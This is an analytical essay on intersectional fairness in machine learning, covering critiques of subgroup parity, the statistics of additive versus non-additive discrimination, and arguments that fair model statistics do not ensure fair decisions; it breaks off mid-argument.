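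Other researchers have largely accepted the problem. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) agrees that metrics may repeat the gerrymandering they were meant to prevent, and recommends involving more stakeholders in their design. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) finds it still unclear when an auditor should stop adding intersections. *Intersectional Fairness* (2023) recommends checking fairness across the combination of all protected attributes in a dataset, because fairness at that level implies fairness at every coarser one. This determines how finely to divide people by the attributes already chosen, but leaves open which attributes to include.

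Some commentators suggested to Kong that auditors should use only the attributes the law protects. She replies that the law can leave out people who need protection. Protection against discrimination over sexual orientation or gender identity is fairly new in American law and in international human rights law. An auditor who followed the law a few decades ago would have ignored both attributes.

### The airport body scanner

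Kong relies most on a real case, which Costanza-Chock (2018) describes in *Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination*. Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary and transgender, went through security at Detroit's airport in June 2017. An officer pressed a button to choose whether the scanner compared each traveller's body with a male or a female norm. Costanza-Chock's body differed from the female norm, and the scanner marked their chest as suspicious if the officer pressed "male". MIT News reports that the machine nearly always flagged them for a search by hand.

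The news site ProPublica reported in 2019 that the scanners were also prone to false alarms over Afros, braids and twists, which are popular with Black women. Kong therefore expects Black nonbinary travellers to have an even higher rate of false alarms.

An advocate of subgroup parity would compare false alarm rates across combinations of race and gender. But the scanner had no nonbinary setting, so its records didn't identify any travellers as nonbinary. Without that data, no test of statistical relevance could have picked out this group. Kong calls an attribute an "unobserved characteristic" if it affects how people are treated but the system doesn't record it. She concludes that deciding which groups are relevant is a political question as well as a statistical one.

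An auditor could have measured the problem in this example without using the categories built into the machine, by recruiting nonbinary volunteers, sending them through the scanner and counting the alarms. But someone has to know about a group before recruiting volunteers from it, and here that knowledge came from travellers' own accounts.

The official response also fits Kong's argument. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, now describes the male and female buttons as past practice (*Transgender/Non-Binary/Gender Nonconforming*). TSA (2022) promised gender-neutral screening and an update to the scanners' algorithm, and credited its work with community groups. It planned to remove gender from the procedure, whereas an auditor seeking parity would have needed to add a third gender to the data.

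### What a distribution leaves out

Kong also argues that parity misunderstands fairness. Young thought a theory of justice should start from domination and oppression instead of distribution. Her first objection was that focusing on who gets what hides the institutions that decide it.

Kong applies this objection to mortgages. In 2017 American lenders rejected 18.4% of Black applicants and 8.8% of white ones. A 2019 study found that lenders were 73% more likely to refuse non-heterosexual couples than otherwise similar heterosexual ones. A developer could equalise these rejection rates in a model without changing the credit scoring system, which Kong says favours landlords, or the wealth gap that slavery and segregation left between Black and white families. She accepts that more equal rates would be desirable, but denies that an algorithm's fairness depends on them alone.

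Young's second complaint was that some things can't be shared out like goods. She described opportunity as a matter of "doing more than having". A person has an opportunity if the conditions around them let them act. In Kong's essay for the Blog of the APA, a company gives eight combinations of race, gender and disability the same 30% chance of being hired. Those rates could be accurate even if the company's offices had stairs and no lift, which could keep some disabled people from working there.

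Stereotypes are another example. Kong cites Safiya Noble's research on Google's search results. A search for "three black teenagers" returned police mug shots, while one for "three white teenagers" returned wholesome pictures. Searches for unprofessional hairstyles returned images of Black women. Google corrected these results after they spread on social media, but the harm was an insult to people's dignity, and Kong doubts that a later correction or payment can fully make up for it.

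A researcher could still measure this kind of harm, for instance by counting the mug shots. But parity would be a poor goal, because Google could have reached it by showing mug shots of white teenagers too. The mortgage case is less favourable to Kong, since we learn of the problem from the rejection rates. An unequal distribution can be good evidence of an unjust institution even if equalising the distribution wouldn't reform it. Kong's own distinction between weak and strong fairness builds on this point.

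### A review of thirty papers

Kong generalises about the literature from a few prominent papers. Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) checked the generalisation more systematically in *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*. They searched Google Scholar for "intersectionality machine learning", collected 75 relevant papers, and kept the 30 that appeared in AI conferences, journals and books.

They then looked for six themes that the sociologists Patricia Hill Collins and Sirma Bilge consider central to intersectionality. For each theme they wrote three or four questions, such as whether a paper mentions power. They counted a paper as engaging with a theme if it answered at least one of the questions, even implicitly.

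| Theme | What it concerns | Share of the 30 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | How many social factors and needs combine | 97% |
| Social inequality | How inequalities form and persist | 83% |
| Social justice | Action to reduce injustice | 83% |
| Relationality | How groups, institutions and research choices affect one another | 60% |
| Social context | The history and place in which a system operates | 57% |
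| Social power | Who makes decisions and who is subject to them | 53% |

Almost every paper that Ovalle and colleagues reviewed dealt with complexity, which in this field often means checking many groups. Only about half discussed power, even though a single mention could be enough to count. When the review counted only papers that answered at least three questions, the share covering relationality fell from 60% to 7%, or about two papers.

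Reading the scholarship on intersectionality seemed to go with a broader approach. Of the 22 papers that cited it, 64% discussed power, compared with 25% of the other eight. (A later passage gives 53% for the papers that cited it, but that is the figure for all 30.) The papers that attributed bias to the data or the model alone all dealt with complexity, but only 30% of them dealt with power. Several papers described power and inequality at length in their introductions, then only computed a metric across subgroups.

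These results support Kong's description of the field, with some reservations. The sample came from one search, and the comparison group had only eight papers. Three people assessed 11 of the papers, but some of the other 19 may have had only one assessor. The review also measures only what researchers wrote about, not whether their metrics help anyone. Kong's paper was among the 43% that did not state their social context, which was often the United States.

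Ovalle and colleagues want researchers to explain the social assumptions behind subgroup metrics, not to abandon the metrics. They criticize *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, which deals with small samples by using data on larger groups, such as white women and Black men, to help estimate results for Black women. Whether that is reasonable depends on how similar the groups' social circumstances are. The paper also tests its methods on predictions of reoffending. Ovalle and colleagues object to the task itself, because they think such predictions help to sustain selective policing and imprisonment even when error rates are equal.

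### Whether every stopping point is arbitrary

Philosophers had worried about dividing identity groups endlessly before Kong applied that worry to algorithms. In 2002 Nancy Ehrenreich argued that these groups tend to split into ever smaller ones, until only the individual is left. Naomi Zack argued in 2005 that intersectionality divides women into groups with almost nothing in common.

Kong (2022), in *Intersectional Feminist Theory as a Non-Ideal Theory*, replies that these critics treat an identity as an object that stays the same whatever it is combined with. She thinks the meaning of being Asian American changes with circumstances. It can be a stereotype that other people impose, but Asian American women can also make it a basis for solidarity with Black feminists. A fairness metric can't be defended this way, because it needs fixed categories to count people. Kong therefore thinks the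 regress is a problem for subgroup parity but not for intersectionality properly understood.

Gasdaglis and Madva give a reason to doubt that studying oppression instead of attributes avoids the regress. If sexism differs between Black women and white women, then oppression presumably also differs between rich and poor Black women, and so on without end. Kong quotes this passage to explain the regress, but it is about kinds of oppression, not attributes in a dataset. A researcher who studies racism and sexism instead of race and gender still has to decide whether to include class, disability and age.

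The regress could also harm the people intersectionality is supposed to help. Gasdaglis and Madva imagine twelve Asian American women who sue over racial and sexual harassment. If every difference between people changed the nature of the discrimination, the defendants could argue that a middle-class Vietnamese American woman and a working-class Chinese American woman had not suffered the same wrong, which would leave the plaintiffs without a common claim.

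Gasdaglis and Madva's solution is to treat intersectionality as a regulative ideal, Immanuel Kant's term for an aim that guides inquiry without asserting anything about what the inquirer will find. To reveal and resist injustice, researchers should proceed as if any two social categories might affect each other, without assuming that every pair does. Dividing groups further won't always reveal something, so where to stop is an empirical question. The regress remains, because someone can always ask about another category, but Gasdaglis and Madva consider it productive, like the new questions that follow any scientific result.

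An auditor could follow this advice by dividing a group, checking whether the results change, and looking further where they do. If the new groups are too small to show a clear gap, the auditor still has reason to seek other evidence.

Evidence of harm can also justify a choice of groups. Suppose that in Kong's hiring example 14 of 20 visa holders succeeded, compared with 4 of 10 citizens. With so few people, the gap could be due to chance, but the company could investigate whether managers favour graduates of certain universities. It might also find that visa holders stayed for four years because leaving would have risked their right to live in the country. Their "success" would then partly reflect a lack of freedom. The company already has a record of failing to promote Asian women, which is a reason to examine their treatment first. That reason comes from the kind of structural inquiry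 that Kong recommends.

Federal law provides another reason, because it prohibits employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex, pregnancy, national origin, disability, genetic information and age (40 or over). Kong's objection is convincing if an auditor treats such a list as complete, but weaker if the auditor treats it as a minimum and adds other groups when there is evidence that they need protection.

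A system's purpose further narrows the choice of groups to test. A body scanner responds to body shape, hair and clothing, so its auditors have a reason to test it on transgender travellers, people with braids and people with artificial limbs, but no obvious reason to compare its results for graduates of different universities. The university might matter a great deal for a hiring algorithm trained on past promotions. But the purpose itself can be controversial, as the dispute over predicting reoffending shows, and an auditor who accepts it without question may miss the main injustice.

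None of these reasons settles exactly which groups to include, so two careful auditors could choose differently. Kong is right that people can challenge any choice as arbitrary, but that doesn't make every choice arbitrary. Her argument succeeds against auditors who leave a group out only because it is hard to measure, but it doesn't show that evidence, law and purpose are no better than convenience as reasons for choosing groups.

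Sceptics of intersectionality add that comparing subgroups should not replace comparing broader groups. In *The Metaphysics of Intersectionality Revisited*, Lawford-Smith and Phelan distinguish six things people might mean when they say feminism must be intersectional, and conclude that none of them justifies abandoning the study of sex on its own. They do not object to intersectionality as a method that reminds feminists not to generalise from privileged women to all women, but they think most of its advocates want more than that.

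There is also a statistical reason to keep the broader category. Suppose a lender approves 45% of 1,000 women and 50% of 1,000 men. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But if an auditor divides each sex into 16 equal subgroups by race, age and other attributes, each comparison of matching subgroups has a typical sampling error of about nine percentage points. A five-point disadvantage affecting every group of women could therefore go unnoticed in each comparison.

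## Whether the metrics detect discrimination specific to a combination

A subgroup metric can show that a lender approves Black women at a lower rate than any other group, but this might be because the lender disadvantages women and also disadvantages Black people. When Crenshaw called Black women's experience greater than "the sum of racism and sexism", she meant a non-additive effect, a disadvantage at a combination of attributes that is not the sum of the disadvantages attached to each. *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness* (Kanubala and Valera, 2025) tested whether the usual metrics detect such effects.

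### Four kinds of discrimination

Kanubala and Valera's definitions use three quantities. Two are marginal gaps, which are the difference in approval rates between all women and all men, and between all Black and all white applicants. The third is the interaction:

interaction = P(Black women) − P(white women) − P(Black men) + P(white men)

where P is a group's approval rate. Suppose a lender approves 50% of white men and 40% each of white women and Black men. Addition predicts 30% for Black women, ten points less for gender and ten for race. If the lender approves 30% of them, the interaction is zero. If it approves 20%, the interaction is −10 points.

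Kanubala and Valera then generated a loan dataset for each kind of discrimination and one with no bias. The coefficients control how strongly gender, race and their combination affect the decision.

| Kind of discrimination | Marginal gaps | Interaction | Coefficients: gender, race, combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Neither | No | 0, 0, 0 |
| Single-axis | One | No | 2.00, 0, 0 |
| Multiple | Both | No | 0.85, 0.90, 0 |
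| Intersectional | Neither | Yes | 0, 0, 2.00 |
| Compounded | Both | Yes | 1.00, 0.90, 1.18 |

Multiple and intersectional discrimination are easy to confuse, as one of Kanubala and Valera's real examples shows. In a study of job applications, women with Turkish names got fewer interviews than women with German names, and fewer still if they wore a headscarf. Kanubala and Valera call this intersectional, but two separate disadvantages would add up to the same pattern. To tell the difference, a researcher would also need results for women with German names who wore headscarves.

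Each dataset had 10,000 imaginary applicants, about half of them women and half Black. Kanubala and Valera computed four metrics on the loan decisions. The first, demographic disparity, is one minus the worst-case ratio. The next two, slift and elift, are ratios from Morina and colleagues. Slift compares a subgroup's approval rate with another subgroup's, and elift compares it with the overall rate. The fourth is Kearns and colleagues' weighted gap. Kanubala and Valera also trained a classifier on each dataset and applied eight metrics, including differential fairness, to its predictions.

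The scores on the loan decisions were lowest for the unbiased data, then rose from single-axis to intersectional to multiple to compounded bias. When Kanubala and Valera strengthened either the additive effects or the interaction alone, all four metrics rose. They concluded that the metrics are more sensitive to additive than to non-additive discrimination and cannot distinguish between the two.

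### Why the second conclusion is stronger than the first

The second conclusion doesn't need an experiment. Here are three imaginary lenders, each with equal numbers of applicants in the four groups.

| Approval rate | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender 1 | 50% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 0 |
| Lender 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 30% | −20 points |
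| Lender 3 | 40% | 50% | 40% | 30% | −20 points |

Lenders 1 and 3 have the same four rates in a different order, so they must get the same score on every metric that Kanubala and Valera computed on loan decisions. Both have a worst-case ratio of 0.6 and a largest weighted gap of 0.025. Differential fairness doesn't distinguish them either, because ε is 0.51 for both. Yet lender 1 disadvantages women and Black people separately, while lender 3 treats Black applicants worse only if they are women. The metrics don't use information about which attributes two subgroups share, which is needed to calculate an interaction. *Beyond base metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) describes combining many subgroup results as an often overlooked step in measuring fairness, and information about shared attributes is one of the things an auditor can lose in that step.

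The first conclusion, that the metrics respond more to additive bias, is doubtful. Lender 2 has only interaction bias, yet its worst-case ratio is the same as lender 1's and its largest weighted gap, 0.0375, is higher.

The "intersectional" dataset also does not meet Kanubala and Valera's own definition. Like lender 2, it has an effect only on Black women. But Black women are half of all women, so lender 2 approves 40% of women and 50% of men, and the gap between Black and white applicants is also 10 percentage points. In general, when the four groups are equal in size, an effect of size d on Black women alone produces a gap of d/2 on each attribute. Under their definition, this dataset would therefore be compounded.

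The fairness gerrymandering example, in which a classifier accepts only Black men and white women, does meet the definition. Both marginal gaps are zero and the interaction is −200 points. The metrics detect it, since the worst-case ratio is zero, the most unequal result possible. But the example also shows that the definition is odd. With four groups of equal size, both marginal gaps can be zero only if Black women and white men have the same approval rate, which is not the situation Crenshaw described.

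Kanubala and Valera also did not match the size of the effects across datasets. The coefficients shift Black women's chances by a total of 1.75 in the multiple-bias data and 2.00 in the intersectional data, while white men's shift is zero in both. If nothing else differed, a metric that compares the highest and lowest approval rates would be higher for the intersectional data, apart from sampling error. The reported score was higher for the multiple-bias data, so something else must have contributed, perhaps the paths in the simulation by which gender and race can also affect education, income and the size of the loan.

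Chance is another possibility, because Kanubala and Valera drew each dataset only once. With about 2,500 people in each subgroup, the typical sampling error in a gap between two approval rates is at most about 1.4 percentage points, which matters only if the true gaps were small. The published charts can't show whether they were, because they rescale each metric so that its lowest score across the datasets is 0 and its highest is 1. The rescaling also undermines the claim that the metrics give no false alarms, because the unbiased dataset would score 0 even if its raw score were high, as long as the other datasets scored higher.

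### "Non-additive" depends on the scale

Kanubala and Valera define an interaction by subtracting approval rates, but the four-fifths rule and differential fairness both use ratios. The same approval rates can show an interaction under one method and not the other.

| White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Interaction in differences | Interaction in ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
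| 50% | 40% | 40% | 30% | None | Yes: ratios predict 32% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 32% | Yes: differences predict 30% | None |

White women's and Black men's rates are each four-fifths of white men's. If the two disadvantages multiply, Black women's rate should be 0.8 × 0.8 × 50%, or 32%. In the first row, Black women's rate is exactly what we would expect if the disadvantages add, but lower than if they multiply. In the second row, it is what we would expect if they multiply, but higher than if they add.

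Ratios can even give opposite results for refusals and approvals. The refusal rates in the first row are 50%, 60%, 60% and 70%. Multiplying the ratios of refusals predicts a 72% refusal rate for Black women, so their actual rate of 70% is slightly better than expected. But multiplying the ratios of approvals predicts a 32% approval rate, so their actual rate of 30% is slightly worse than expected. Differences don't have this problem, because a one-point fall in the approval rate is always a one-point rise in the refusal rate.

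Epidemiologists have dealt with the same issue for decades. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, use lung cancer data in which the risk was 1.1 per 1,000 for people with neither exposure, 6.7 for those exposed to asbestos, 9.5 for smokers and 45 for people with both. Adding the two effects predicts a risk of about 15 per 1,000 for people with both, which is far too low, while multiplying them predicts about 58, which is too high. They note that if both factors affect the outcome, there must be an interaction on at least one of the two scales, additive or multiplicative. So an auditor who reports "an interaction" without naming the scale may have found only that race and gender both affect the outcome.

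VanderWeele and Knol advise checking both differences and ratios, but they give a practical reason to always include differences, which show how many people are affected. Removing asbestos would prevent about 36 cases per 1,000 smokers and fewer than 6 per 1,000 non-smokers, even though asbestos multiplies the risk by more among non-smokers. Differences also fit Crenshaw's use of the word "sum".

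The Gender Shades results show how much the additive and multiplicative scales can differ on real data. For IBM's product, adding the effects of gender and skin type predicts an error rate of 18.8% for darker women. The actual rate was 34.7%, almost 16 percentage points higher. Multiplying the effects predicts an impossible 284%, because the error rate for lighter men was only 0.3%. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore found a non-additive effect on the scale of differences, although the error rates they reported don't separate this effect from the rest of the gap.

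The scale problem also affects Kanubala and Valera's data. Their simulated lender approves applicants whose total score exceeds a threshold, so the coefficients add up in the scores, not in the approval rates. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, half of white men exceed the threshold, and being a woman or being Black each lowers the score by one standard deviation. The approval rates are then 50% for white men, 16% for white women, 16% for Black men and 2% for Black women. These rates have an interaction of about +20 percentage points, because a rate can't fall below zero. The "multiple" dataset may therefore contain an interaction too.

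### Testing for a departure from addition

Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, built a direct test for interactions. They wrote 10,000 descriptions of imaginary Indian people, varying gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, religion and caste, and had language models answer 82 questions about each person's personality and mental health. They then used a regression to predict the average answers for each pair of attributes by adding the effects of the single attributes, and flagged pairs whose actual averages differed from the prediction by more than chance would explain.

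A common rule in audits of language models calls a combination intersectional if it fares worse than each of its attributes alone. Two ordinary biases can satisfy that rule by adding up, even if they don't interact. In artificial data without any interactions, the common rule wrongly flagged an average of 66 of 738 pairs, while the new test flagged an average of 0.09. On the real answers of 13 open models, the common rule flagged 7.1% of pairs and the new test flagged 3.0%. Only about nine pairs per model were flagged by both.

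The scale also affects the new test's results. When Rahul and colleagues rounded their artificial answers to the few options on a questionnaire, it raised at least one false alarm in 20% of the datasets, partly because rounding itself creates departures from addition.

An interaction isn't necessarily harmful, either. In the clearest case, a typical model rated people described as both transgender and queer 0.28 points less anxious, on a scale from 0 to 21, than the separate effects of the two labels would predict. Rewording the questions weakened or removed the effect in most models. Rahul and colleagues say that an auditor has to judge separately whether an interaction is harmful.

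### Causal readings of intersectionality

An interaction in observed rates may have nothing to do with how a lender treats race and gender. For example, Black women in one city may have applied for larger loans that year. *Causally Interpreting Intersectionality Theory* (Bright, Malinsky and Thompson, 2016) argues that some characteristic claims about intersectionality are causal claims, which researchers can draw as a graph and test. The paper responds to social scientists who had found it hard to derive testable predictions from the theory, and to doubts about whether belonging to a demographic category can cause anything.

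One easy causal test for a language model is to change only the labels in a description. Rahul and colleagues changed only the caste label, only the class label, both or neither. In 12 of the 13 models, moving from Brahmin to Dalit and from rich to poor working class produced a larger interaction than two minor changes used for comparison. The main test had missed this interaction because too few descriptions had each combination of caste and class.

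Changing a label shows how a model responds to the label, but not how caste and poverty affected the person's schooling or work history before the model was involved. The discrimination in the General Motors case happened at that earlier stage. Under the company's seniority rule, changing a worker's race and sex on paper while keeping her hiring date would not have changed whether she lost her job. A causal graph could still represent the discrimination, with race and sex jointly affecting when the company hired someone, and the hiring date affecting who lost a job. Kanubala and Valera also recommend causal methods to separate direct, indirect and interaction effects.

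### The structural reply

Kong and other structural critics could accept all these corrections and still object that an interaction term is a statistic about attributes, not racism and sexism. Health researchers have had a similar argument. Agénor (2020), in *Future Directions for Incorporating Intersectionality Into Quantitative Population Health Research*, finds that most quantitative studies examine how multiple identities, rather than multiple social inequalities, affect health.

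Neither "structural" nor "non-additive" implies the other, though Kanubala and Valera often write them together as if one did. Lender 1's two gaps could both come from structural oppression, such as low wages for women and segregated housing for Black families, and still add up exactly. Conversely, a model's slightly low anxiety rating for an imaginary person is non-additive but is little evidence about institutions.

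Crenshaw's account supports the critics here, because discrimination specifically against Black women was only one of the kinds she described. A metric that responded only to non-additive effects would detect that kind and miss the rest. The usual metrics are therefore not defective just because they respond to additive disadvantage, but it is a mistake to describe the result as discrimination specific to a combination.

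### What a metric would have to report

We can distinguish these cases with four numbers, but not with a single score. Epidemiologists use a method proposed by Jackson and colleagues, which *Intersectional equity in health care* applied to the use of health services in northern Sweden. The method takes the gap between the most advantaged group and the doubly disadvantaged group and splits it into a part for each attribute and an excess, which is the interaction.

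| | Total gap | Gender part | Race part | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender 1 | −20 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Lender 2 | −20 | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| Lender 3 | −10 | +10 | 0 | −20 |

The gender part compares white women with white men, rather than all women with all men. This also fixes Kanubala and Valera's definition, because lender 2 now has no gap on either attribute alone.

An auditor would also need to report the group rates, so that readers can check the ratios, and a margin of error for the excess. That margin is wide because the excess combines the sampling errors of four groups. With 100 applicants in each group, lender 2's excess of −20 points would have a 95% margin of about 19 points either way. Estimating an interaction as precisely as a simple gap between two groups takes about twice as many people per group. The number of interactions also grows with the number of attributes. Ten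 two-valued attributes have 45 pairs, and combinations of three add more. For many small groups, an auditor will be able to establish that people fare badly long before establishing whether their disadvantage exceeds the sum of the disadvantages associated with each attribute.

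## The argument that fairness requires more than estimating model properties

Suppose an auditor had enough data to report every subgroup's approval rate and every interaction, all with narrow margins of error. The lender would still be approving the same people as before. Himmelreich and colleagues make a related concession after setting out the intersectionality problem. A commitment to intersectionality and fairness, they write, likely requires "a broader set of actions than estimating certain properties of models". They cite three works on intersectional and feminist machine learning and then go back to estimation, so the remark could mean at least three things:

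- The measurement claim: measuring a model does not by itself make anything fairer.
- The insufficiency claim: equalising a model's statistics across groups is not enough for fairness.
- The category claim: a model's statistics are not what fairness is about.

Critics often support one of these claims with evidence for another, so it helps to take them separately.

### Measuring a gap does not close it

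The argument for the measurement claim is short.

1. A fairness metric describes a model's decisions or errors.
2. Describing them leaves them as they were.
3. So nobody gets fairer treatment until someone acts on the description.

Hardly anyone would deny that fairness requires more than estimating model properties. After Gender Shades, the companies improved their products, whereas British police forces lobbied to keep a face recognition tool that they knew was biased. The claim is still worth making because organisations sometimes offer a measurement in place of action. According to Fazelpour and Lipton's *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, the hiring company pymetrics advertised its system as proven free of gender and ethnic bias on the basis of a single metric, statistical parity.

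The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote a standard textbook on fairness in machine learning, has become sceptical of bias audits. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, reports that vendors of hiring software use these audits as a selling point. As far as he knows, none has let outsiders test whether its product can predict how well someone will do a job. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses to a video interview, one tool gave the candidate a much higher score. Narayanan is unsure whether the audits are merely ineffective or do harm by delaying deeper reforms, and this question is hard to test.

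### One set of scores under five policies

The insufficiency claim has more content, and most of the structural critics hold some version of it.

1. How fairly an institution treats people depends on what it does with a model's output, as well as on the output.
2. Institutions can do very different things with the same output.
3. So equal statistics in a model cannot guarantee fair treatment.

An imaginary county illustrates the second premise. It has 1,000 defendants in each of two groups, A and B, and a tool that scores each person's risk of reoffending as high, medium or low. In both groups, 60% of people with a high score would reoffend, 30% with a medium score and 10% with a low one. Group A has 300 high scores, 300 medium and 400 low. Group B has 100 high, 300 medium and 600 low.

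Under some policies, defendants can appeal against detention if they have a lawyer. An appeal hearing frees half of the people who would not have reoffended, and nobody else. A tenth of the people in group A and half of those in group B can afford a lawyer.

| Policy | People harmed by an error | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jail for high scores, no appeal | Those in jail who would not have reoffended | 120 of 690 (17.4%) | 40 of 790 (5.1%) |
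| Jail for high and medium scores, no appeal | The same | 330 of 690 (47.8%) | 250 of 790 (31.6%) |
| Jail for high scores, appeal with a free lawyer | The same | 60 of 690 (8.7%) | 20 of 790 (2.5%) |
| Jail for high scores, appeal with a paid lawyer | The same | 114 of 690 (16.5%) | 30 of 790 (3.8%) |
| Help for high scores | Those who reoffend after getting no help | 130 of 310 (41.9%) | 150 of 210 (71.4%) |

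If a high score leads to jail, the tool's mistakes mainly harm group A. If it leads to an offer of housing or drug treatment, an unnecessary offer does little harm, and the people who lose out are those the tool misses, who are a much larger share of group B than of group A. The model's error rates are the same under both policies, but a different group is disadvantaged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar argument about COMPAS, in which the tool's extra false positives for Black people seem unfair to them if the result is prison, but not if it is a beneficial service.

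Lowering the threshold for jail to include medium scores raises the ratio between the two groups' false positive rates from 0.29 to 0.66. An auditor using the worst-case ratio would therefore report progress, even though the number of people jailed needlessly rises from 160 to 580. The scores are the same and equally well calibrated.

Someone has to choose that threshold, and Narayanan thinks researchers tend to avoid the question. He cites a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson that asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The answers implied that even a short jail stay is so harmful that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify jailing them.

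Appeals don't affect the model's error rates. Free lawyers halve the harm in both groups. Paid lawyers also reduce it, but they help group B more, so the false positive rate after appeals is 4.4 times as high in group A as in group B, up from 3.4 times.

Narayanan describes a similar case from Stevenson's research in Kentucky. When the state introduced a risk tool, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, although the tool was no more biased than the judges had been. Within the same county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups. The gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did, which an audit of the tool alone would not have shown.

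A defender of fairness metrics could point out that every entry in the table is a statistic. An auditor who compared the groups after the appeals would find the problem with paid lawyers. The example is therefore an argument against measuring only the model, not against measurement in general.

### Weak and strong fairness

Kong distinguishes weak fairness, which means removing bias from an algorithm after someone has discovered it, from strong fairness, which means using algorithms to challenge oppression and make society fairer. She classifies subgroup parity as weak fairness, though she considers it a step forward.

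Kong's main example is a tool that predicts reoffending. Before asking about its error rates, she asks what it is for. A court could use it to keep people in jail for longer, or to help them avoid the poverty, violence and addiction that might lead them back to crime. She asks how the risk ratings would change if the purpose were rehabilitation, and leaves the question to future research.

Part of the answer is that developers of a rehabilitation tool would have to estimate how much each kind of help would change each person's prospects. Two defendants might have the same 60% risk of reoffending. If homelessness is the main reason for one defendant's risk, a place to live would greatly reduce it, but housing might make no difference for the other. Narayanan makes this point about students at risk of dropping out of college. One may be struggling with the work while another plans to leave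 and start a company, and only the first would gain much from academic counselling. A risk score doesn't distinguish people who would benefit from a kind of help from those who wouldn't.

So strong fairness also depends on estimates, although someone has to settle the tool's purpose first. It demands that an algorithm not serve an unjust purpose and that it actively improve society. A lender could make accurate decisions, explain them honestly and hear appeals, yet do nothing about the wealth gap between Black and white families. It would meet the first demand but not the second. The claim that fairness requires more than estimating model properties doesn't depend on the second demand, which needs a separate argument about what a lender owes to people whom others have wronged.

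### Formal and substantive fairness

Green (2022) takes a similar distinction from law and political philosophy in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*. Formal equality means judging everyone by the same standard at the moment of decision, while substantive equality means removing the social hierarchies that put some groups below others. In Green's account, formal fairness concerns only the inputs and outputs of one decision, and substantive fairness also includes the inequalities that people bring to the decision and the consequences for those who receive an unfavorable one.

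Green's best argument is that using a risk tool can be unjust even if the tool never makes a mistake. In the imaginary county, such a tool would flag exactly the 310 people in group A and the 210 in group B who would reoffend. Both error rates would be zero in both groups, and the predictions would be equally reliable for both, so the fairness metrics would no longer conflict. But the county would jail almost 50% more people from group A. Foulds and Pan argued that such a difference in risk may result from injustice. If it does, Green would say that the county is punishing the group for what others did to it.

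The perfect tool is a problem for metrics that compare errors, but less of a problem for statistical parity and differential fairness, which compare outcomes and would show the gap between 31% and 21%. Equalising those rates wouldn't guarantee justice either, because the county could do it by jailing another 100 people from group B, none of whom would have reoffended.

Green proposes two kinds of reform outside the decision itself. The relational response reduces the differences between groups that come from social hierarchy, and the structural response reduces the harm to people who get an unfavourable decision. In American college admissions, for example, disputes over affirmative action are bitter partly because Black and white students receive very different schooling, and partly because a degree is a reliable route to a comfortable life. Governments could narrow the gap in schooling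 and create more good careers for people without degrees.

Both reforms would ease the conflict between metrics. If the two groups reoffended at the same rate, the impossibility theorem that computer scientists proved after the COMPAS dispute would not apply. If a high score no longer meant jail, unequal error rates would do less harm. Green calls this an escape from the impossibility of fairness, though the theorem remains true. The reforms would take years, and the county has 2,000 defendants to deal with now.

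### Ideal and non-ideal theory

Fazelpour and Lipton trace the limits of fairness metrics to a method that political philosophers call ideal theory. An ideal theorist describes a perfectly just world and uses it to judge the actual one. A non-ideal theorist starts with an injustice that people are complaining about, looks for its causes and asks who should correct it. Fazelpour and Lipton see most research on algorithmic fairness as small-scale ideal theory. Researchers imagine a fair world in which some statistic is equal across groups, measure how far a model falls short of that equality, and adjust the model to bring it closer.

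The method can mislead because there may be many ways to bring the world closer to an ideal in one respect. Someone whose ideal is a society that ignores race might conclude that colleges should end affirmative action, even if that would prolong the effects of past racism.

Fazelpour and Lipton identify several related problems with fairness metrics. The first is that comparing groups can miss violations of rights. For example, a judge who denied parole to every prisoner, whatever the facts, would have equal denial rates across groups but would still wrong many prisoners.

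Like Kong, they object that metrics ignore the causes of a gap. In American higher education, Asian students are overrepresented relative to white students despite past discrimination against them, while Black students are underrepresented because of past discrimination. A simple parity metric would count both gaps as violations, though colleges might have good reason to respond to them differently.

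A remedy that ignores causes can also hurt the people it is for. Fazelpour and Lipton describe an admissions algorithm for a computer science graduate programme. It had to admit men and women at equal rates without using gender directly, so it favoured applicants whose other characteristics were more common among women. This helped women applying in human-computer interaction, where there were already more of them, but disadvantaged women applying in machine learning, where there were fewer. The programme would have had equal admission rates overall while discouraging women from entering the fields that most lacked them.

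Finally, a metric doesn't identify who is responsible for a gap. If schools gave some applicants a worse education, an employer's unequal hiring rates may partly reflect the schools' discrimination. The employer still has to decide how much of that discrimination to make up for.

Fazelpour and Lipton nevertheless consider many metrics useful for finding disparities that need investigation. Sahlgren goes further in *When the Ideal Does Not Compute*, arguing that six non-ideal approaches complement the usual metrics. These approaches include reducing known wrongs without defining perfect fairness, ranking the models that a developer could build, and treating parity as a goal to reach in stages. For example, a developer still needs a measure to rank two imperfect models. But Sahlgren agrees with the critics that fair predictions may not lead to fair decisions, because the people using a model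 may misread its output or add their own biases.

### Whether algorithmic fairness is a category error

Narayanan suspects that calling an algorithm fair is a category error. A category error attributes to something a property that things of its kind can't have, such as a colour to a number.

1. The question of whether an algorithm is fair is either about the algorithm's statistics or about the whole system that makes the decision.
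2. The algorithm's statistics have only a tenuous connection to what happens to people.
3. Nobody can judge the whole system by examining the algorithm alone.
4. So an algorithm's statistics can't settle whether it is fair, on either interpretation.

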